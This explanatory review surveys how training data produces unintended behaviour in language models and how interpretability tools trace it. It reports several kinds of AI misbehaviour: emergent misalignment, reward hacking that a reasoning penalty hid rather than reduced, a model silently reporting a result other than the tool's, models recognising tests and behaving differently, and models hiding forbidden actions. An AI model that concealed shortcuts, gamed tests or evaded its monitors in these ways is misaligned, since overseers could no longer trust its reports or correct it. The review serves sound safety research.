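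In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours, it had found roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model to 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised the data for this same audit, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of the training.

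The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the methods may damage abilities it did not measure. A developer who used such a search to make a model validate users less would therefore need to test warmth separately.

### Why adding is often easier than removing

Removing data works best when a program can recognise the relevant content and the model has not yet learned it. Medical content meets both conditions if it is filtered before pretraining. Refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter from the Olmo data, met both conditions at a later stage, because the model learned it during SFT from examples that were easy to recognise.

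Adding a behaviour usually takes fewer examples than removing one. A developer who tries to remove a behaviour by deleting data has to find nearly everything that teaches it, including indirect evidence, whereas adding one only takes enough consistent examples. In Google DeepMind's experiments, changing a small number of answers increased blackmail, but deleting the prompts linked to the habit barely reduced it. Developers can often correct a fault by adding examples of the opposite behaviour, as the agents did when they trained models on answers that resisted the user's mistaken beliefs.

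Both parts of this pattern have exceptions. Toxic text is often recognisable, and filtering it out before pretraining makes a model less toxic at first. But after later correction, that model can be more toxic than one pretrained on some toxic text.

"Fewer examples" can still mean a lot of text. The documents that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining were a small share of the data but contained about 5.5 billion tokens. Similar amounts of text can also have different effects. Documents about aligned AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points on questions related to them, while a similar amount about misaligned AI raised it by only 6.

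Adding data can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding false information about the dangerous subject, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about that subject. They suspect the new documents made the models more familiar with biology without teaching them a consistent set of false beliefs.

A few examples can be enough to add a behaviour, but they can also add another that they don't show. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions and answers to teach models habits such as explaining science in the style of a playful rubber duck. They had first trained some of the models on documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science this way and also discourages human friendships. The documents alone produced neither habit. But after learning the rubber-duck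 style, these models also began urging users to let their friendships fade, although none of the 1,000 examples taught this. Models that had not been trained on the documents learned only the style.

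## Why does training on one behaviour change others?

Commercial products also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of them, ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming because an occasional mention was harmless.

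The creatures appeared more often with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

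The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI also took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing creature words with those that didn't, for the same tasks. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This would be expected if the reward strengthened a single tendency that affects answers in both settings. With made-up numbers, tripling that tendency could raise the share of answers that mention goblins from 3% to 9% with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it.

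OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as SFT data, so mentions of goblins in one round of training could lead to more in the next. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence is mostly correlational. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed only the reward, and no results for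 a model trained entirely after the fixes.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how this kind of training leads a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, and Rosser and Lee later reproduced it with risky financial advice.

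Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone had not caused it. What the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter. The model trained without the educational framing still gave mostly normal answers. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance.

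Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested whether bad advice also causes it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than blatant ones.

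Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect is not simply a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also caused misalignment. A reward score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training draws on something the model already represents.

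### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for it by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 whose activation had risen most on the test questions. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see which directions changed its behaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other top features relate to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

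This suggests that emergent misalignment spreads as bold type did in the earlier persona example, except that the character involved gives bad advice instead of being a polite assistant. Training on bad advice also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features linked to explaining and advising became less active after this training. Strengthening one of them reduced misalignment to below 1%.

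Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, so such characters could come from ordinary pretraining text.

A second explanation, which Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued for in 2026, is that a model learns to be broadly misaligned because that is easier than learning to misbehave in one subject only. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues based this on measures of how efficient and how stable the broad and narrow solutions were.

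A toy model shows how a broad solution could be easier to learn. Suppose the tendency to give harmful advice is a sum of two terms:

tendency = w₁g + w₂m

Here g is a general feature that is active in every answer, m is active only for medical questions, and training starts with both weights at zero. If all the training questions are medical, both features are always active, so either one could account for the harmful answers. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's activation. If g is 3 and m is 1, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, and the general term contributes nine times as much to the harmful tendency (3 × 3 against 1 × 1). For a question about cooking, m is zero, but 90% of the tendency remains. A narrow solution would need w₁ to stay at zero, but the training data contain nothing that would keep it there.

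The two explanations are compatible, because the general feature, g, could be a persona. But only the persona explanation requires this. In the toy model, harmful advice would spread even if g had nothing to do with characters.

### What later tests found

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. No schedule led to clearly better behaviour on other topics at the same training loss. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but varying the learning rate is only one way to look for a narrower one.

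They also fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted answers caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

Nadaf tested the persona explanation on a model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because only the prompt changed, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a few directions from these differences before any harmful training.

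Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the effect depends on something present before fine-tuning. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, perhaps because it could no longer represent a reckless speaker.

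In the same study, insecure code caused misalignment at rates of 1.8–5.2%, no higher than the 4.5–8.0% for the educational version. The contrast Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o may therefore depend on the model or the amount of training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmful training affects other behaviour through ordinary generalisation from similar examples. The researchers averaged a model's activations over the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After harmful training, models behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. The researchers chose the best layer for each combination and averaged over groups of prompts, so the relationship for individual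 prompts is probably weaker.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the resulting misalignment on average. Format also affected where misalignment appeared in the activations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had earlier reported that models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with nearly the same misalignment direction. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, which is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every case.

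Their evidence against personas is less convincing. When they prompted models to act evil, the average correlation between misalignment and distance from the training data was near zero (−0.08). But the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma, so the effect of prompting was too inconsistent to serve as a comparison. A persona could also appear more readily in situations like the ones where training strengthened it. Together, these results most plausibly mean that harmful training strengthens several existing tendencies, some of which resemble characters, and that these tendencies appear most on prompts like the training data.

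The cause remains disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. This makes studies harder to compare.

Researchers also disagree about how easily emergent misalignment can be removed. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and almost eliminated its misalignment by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. The misalignment was easier to remove than the insecure coding that had caused it. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well against misalignment, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

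*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A good score on general tests may also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after later training on harmless data, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training.

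### Habits tied to surface cues

The goblin habit spread beyond the prompt OpenAI had intended it for. A useful habit can also become attached to the wrong kind of prompt. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each made for one purpose, and each may contain accidental patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn these patterns too. In one example, a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room while the son's friend cried. The model treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

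Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for such failures and found some in all seven models they tested. They then looked for the causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has released its training data.

| Cue in the prompt | Misplaced habit | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Answering with unrequested code | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
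| A question about who made an AI model | Crediting Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 examples teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it |
| Mathematics typed in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Inventing results from software the model cannot run | In one dataset, 23% of prompts use LaTeX and 65% of answers use the software |
| "When did this person invent that?" | Denying that the person invented it, even when true | About 250 examples reject false claims about inventions |

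They retrained Tülu 3 to test what caused the habit in the last row. The original examples taught the model to correct questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples with false claims about inventions reduced these mistakes, as did adding questions based on true claims, with straightforward answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

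This correction worked much as it did for the spam filter. The unwanted habit depended on a recognisable cue, and a modest number of examples had linked the habit to that cue. Most of the habits that Rosser and Lee studied had no such cue. However, the retraining experiments did not go beyond SFT, and Murray and colleagues found early evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken these habits.

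Surface cues can also distort the tests developers use to check for side effects. Murray and colleagues reworded 1,500 logic questions in the style of one type of Tülu 3 training data, without changing the problems. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, barely changed. A developer who saw such a drop after an intervention might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at logic.

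### Links that stay hidden until later training

Testing the finished model may miss a side effect that appears only after further training. Hahm and colleagues ran three experiments with invented characters, including the one with Ducky, the rubber duck. Each character had two habits, and the researchers taught the models only one directly.

In models that had first read about the character, the character's other habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. Teaching a similar habit instead had little effect. For instance, when the researchers taught an interest in chemistry rather than the character's interest in quantum mechanics, the other habit appeared in 10% of answers.

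Links between habits can also form chains. For each character, Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who shared the linked habit and had a third one. No document mentioned this third habit together with the habit they later taught the model, but the model learned the third habit too. The table gives results for a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Habit taught | Linked habit | Linked habit when a prompt merely requests the taught one | Third habit after training |
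|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 100% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | 71% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 64% |

In Ducky's case, the third habit was recommending whisky. Nobody could have found this link by searching for a document that mentions both rubber ducks and whisky.

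Overlapping directions do not fully explain the links. Hahm and colleagues computed a steering vector for each taught habit and removed its component along the linked habit's direction. Steering with the remainder still produced the linked habit in up to 60% to 80% of answers. The model seems to have learned an association between the habits, as the persona account predicts.

These links came from documents written to create them, and the tests used only ten questions per habit. It is unclear how often ordinary pretraining text has the same effect. But the prompting results suggest an easy check. Before training a model to sound less reassuring, a developer could instruct it to do so and look for other changes in its behaviour.

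### How well can people predict side effects?

Reading the training data often gives little warning of how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model in unexpected ways. They found 6,575, covering eight behaviours. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

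The search used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five of the other models tested, which had up to 14 billion. For the datasets whose effects were hardest for other language models to predict, the figure was 53%. The effects therefore do not depend only on the quirks of one model, but the models may share associations from similar pretraining text, so this result does not distinguish between the persona account and the view that the data carry the signal.

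In one test, 21 machine learning researchers each read several datasets and chose one of eight possible side effects for each. They chose an effect that the dataset had in 63% of 168 attempts. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time because many datasets had several effects. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 56% to 70%, so the researchers did only slightly better than chance.

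A frontier language model was right 86% of the time. Much of its advantage came from how often it chose resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the datasets increased. On the harder task of naming the exact behaviour the search had targeted, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects are modest and that some disappear when they repeat the training. Their datasets are also artificial and small, at about 150 examples each. But they cite a similar case from a commercial model, in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

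### A penalty that changed words more than actions

Training that appears to reduce the target behaviour may have changed only how the model talks about it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes such a case involving reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning.

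Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

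Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned reward hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. Penalising the phrase "your feelings are valid" could fail in the same way, because a model can stop using the phrase but keep reassuring people in other words.

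## What can interpretability tools say about the cause of a behaviour?

Google's penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often without making it take fewer, so a model's own account can be unreliable evidence of why it behaves as it does. Interpretability tools examine the model's activations and weights instead. Developers use them to look for the computation that produces a behaviour as the model answers, and for clues about which training data led to that behaviour.

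### Probes

A probe for validation, like the ones Rosser and Lee used to score training examples, applies logistic regression to a model's activation h:

probability of validation = 1/(1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training on labelled answers sets the constant b and the vector w, which has one weight for each number in h. The direction of w is the probe's direction. The probability is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2.

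A probe takes almost no computing time to run, but it needs labelled examples and can detect only what the developer thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own set of features without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f, with one number per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

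ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction of length 1, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features so that only a few are active for any one token, and λ sets its strength. Some SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero.

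The penalty affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose sympathy and validation lie along two directions at right angles, and an activation has 3 units of each. Two separate features can rebuild it with a total activity of 6. A single feature pointing diagonally between the two directions needs an activity of about 4.2, so the penalty favours it. If the two traits nearly always appear together, the SAE may learn one feature for the mixture. That feature would not help a developer who wants to remove validation but keep sympathy.

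A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One example is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Labelling can be difficult, and SAEs can miss concepts unpredictably, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

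### Single neurons

Studying a network's own neurons requires no extra training. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies it by a fixed vector, and adds the result to the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* why researchers mostly stopped studying neurons one at a time. A neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, the way a network represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to involve many neurons.

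Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote one of the Gospels. These inputs are otherwise unrelated, and the name was missing from an automated description of them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They confirmed that facts involve many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

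They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to read a neuron's output. An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's last step to it, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens also corrects for what the layers in between would do, by averaging the effects of small changes over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy estimates that distort this average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding those estimates.

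### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built each one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from this description alone.

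The two copies train together to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is now the activation rebuilt from the text. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn more reward. The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

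This objective does not require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on descriptions written by another model, which they had asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that these imagined descriptions introduce unknown biases. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the verbalizer's descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

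The descriptions often get details wrong. For example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer things that are not in the activation. Probes and SAEs perform much simpler calculations, which leave less room for adding such information.

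### Does the model use what a tool finds?

Suppose a probe recognises validating answers 95% of the time. If every validating answer in its training set replied to a distressed user, the probe may have learned to detect distress. Even if it does detect validation, the model may not use that information. Let the model's tendency to write "your feelings are valid" be r · h, where r is the readout vector from the earlier example. Moving the activation a distance c along the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, changes this tendency by

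c × (r · ŵ)

If the two directions are at right angles, r · ŵ is zero and the change has no effect, however accurate the probe is.

Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour by changing the activation along that direction, keeping the input fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Adding the direction shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it shows whether the behaviour depends on it. Researchers compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size, because any large change can disrupt a model.

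Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to test their descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, the description suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave the direction for the intervention:

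h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may have just made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random vector did. Since the edit did not supply an odd number, this is better evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. However, small changes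 to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

When an intervention has no effect, the conclusion is less clear, because later layers can partly make up for a component that researchers have disabled. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists this self-repair among the obstacles to fully understanding a network.

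### What the text descriptions found in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it.

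This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some SFT examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The case shows how activations can help a developer decide what to search for, since a search for Russian text alone would not have revealed the mismatch. Retraining without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the habit.

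In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the same model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features also found an early calculation of a number ending in 91, which influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. A developer who assumed deliberate deception might have tried to correct the wrong problem.

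The descriptions also revealed signs that models recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any one of them mentioned being tested. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding, 26% on a common software benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use. Strengthening or weakening a direction for test awareness raised or lowered the measure as expected, and making prompts more realistic tended to lower it. But the percentages are only useful for comparison. On a blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

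Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could reveal a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, while hiding its reasons. An AI agent then had to find the common motive behind these habits.

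With the text descriptions but no access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools, including an SAE. If attempts were independent, ten of them would find the motive at least once about 72% to 80% of the time, but a developer would still have to recognise the correct report. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, and descriptions of a later layer never mentioned reward models. When the agent could search the pretraining text alone, it often found the documents about the study almost immediately, and the descriptions did not help further.

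They also take a lot of computation to produce. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that simple tools could reveal the subject of the fine-tuning from these shifts.

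In a November 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap similarly compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). They looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour in models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and traits acquired through subliminal learning. These neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find such behaviour from the weights.

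They also found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. This supports the view that narrow training strengthens existing tendencies, as Nadaf's persona experiments also suggested. The same approach indicated that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions and the Jacobian lens. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer who can collect a few hundred validating answers would probably do better to train a probe. Neurons are more useful when the developer has no labels or does not yet know what to look for.

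### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

The auditing game and the neuron study both used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Because researchers know what behaviour they planted, they can check a tool's findings against it. But a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one a model picks up during ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found that their tools worked less well when the fine-tuning data also included unrelated text.

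*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 models of about 1 billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. The researchers taught each quirk in seven ways. Some models learned it after their normal training, from example conversations, documents or preference pairs. Others learned it during their original preference training, from a dataset modified to include the quirk.

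A quirk that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until model versions with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They then applied four tools to prompts or activations: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. For the oracle and steering, another model had to guess the quirk from the results.

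Success in finding a quirk varied widely with the training method, even when the quirk was equally strong. No training method was consistently the easiest to interpret across quirks, tools and models. Quirks from the modified preference data were often among the hardest to find. The researchers also trained 96 student models on answers from the first group, giving each student a different base model from its teacher's. The quirks in these students were generally far harder to detect.

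These were small models with artificial quirks, so the exact differences may not apply to commercial systems. Still, a model probably learns a habit like validating feelings from ordinary assistant data, which makes the habit more like the quirks introduced through the modified preference data than those added afterwards. A tool that easily finds a planted fondness for submarines could therefore miss such a habit.

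### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and Nanda and colleagues on that team reported disappointing results on practical tasks. An ordinary probe can rely on any pattern that happens to separate its examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE features to avoid accidental patterns and work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning.

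Nanda and colleagues had previously judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features. They now consider this a mistake, because a smaller reconstruction error does not show what an SAE can be used for. They still value SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. When researchers already have a clear target, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

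Later results mostly agree. SAEs did not reliably help the agent in Anthropic's auditing game, and Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from SAEs that they left them out of their main comparison. However, the SAE in the auditing game was trained only on general text. In an earlier version of the game, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model under study, so the choice of training data explains some of the failures.

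### How much do researchers need to understand?

The most ambitious goal in interpretability is to reverse-engineer a network completely, identifying its parts and explaining how they work together. This would let developers predict the side effects of removing validation before changing anything, as they can from the word counts in a spam filter. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this is within reach, because SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing and tool use over many steps is harder to analyse than a single prediction. They do not rule out success, but regard full reverse engineering as one bet among several.

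In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests because it recognised them. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can focus too much on improving scores on a stand-in task. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score well and still miss strategic deception.

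Their announcement drew opposing criticisms. One commenter argued that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have justified the work of Newton or Darwin by its expected uses. Another had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and thought the outcome was entirely predictable.

Anthropic's team made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know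 why. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not express and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

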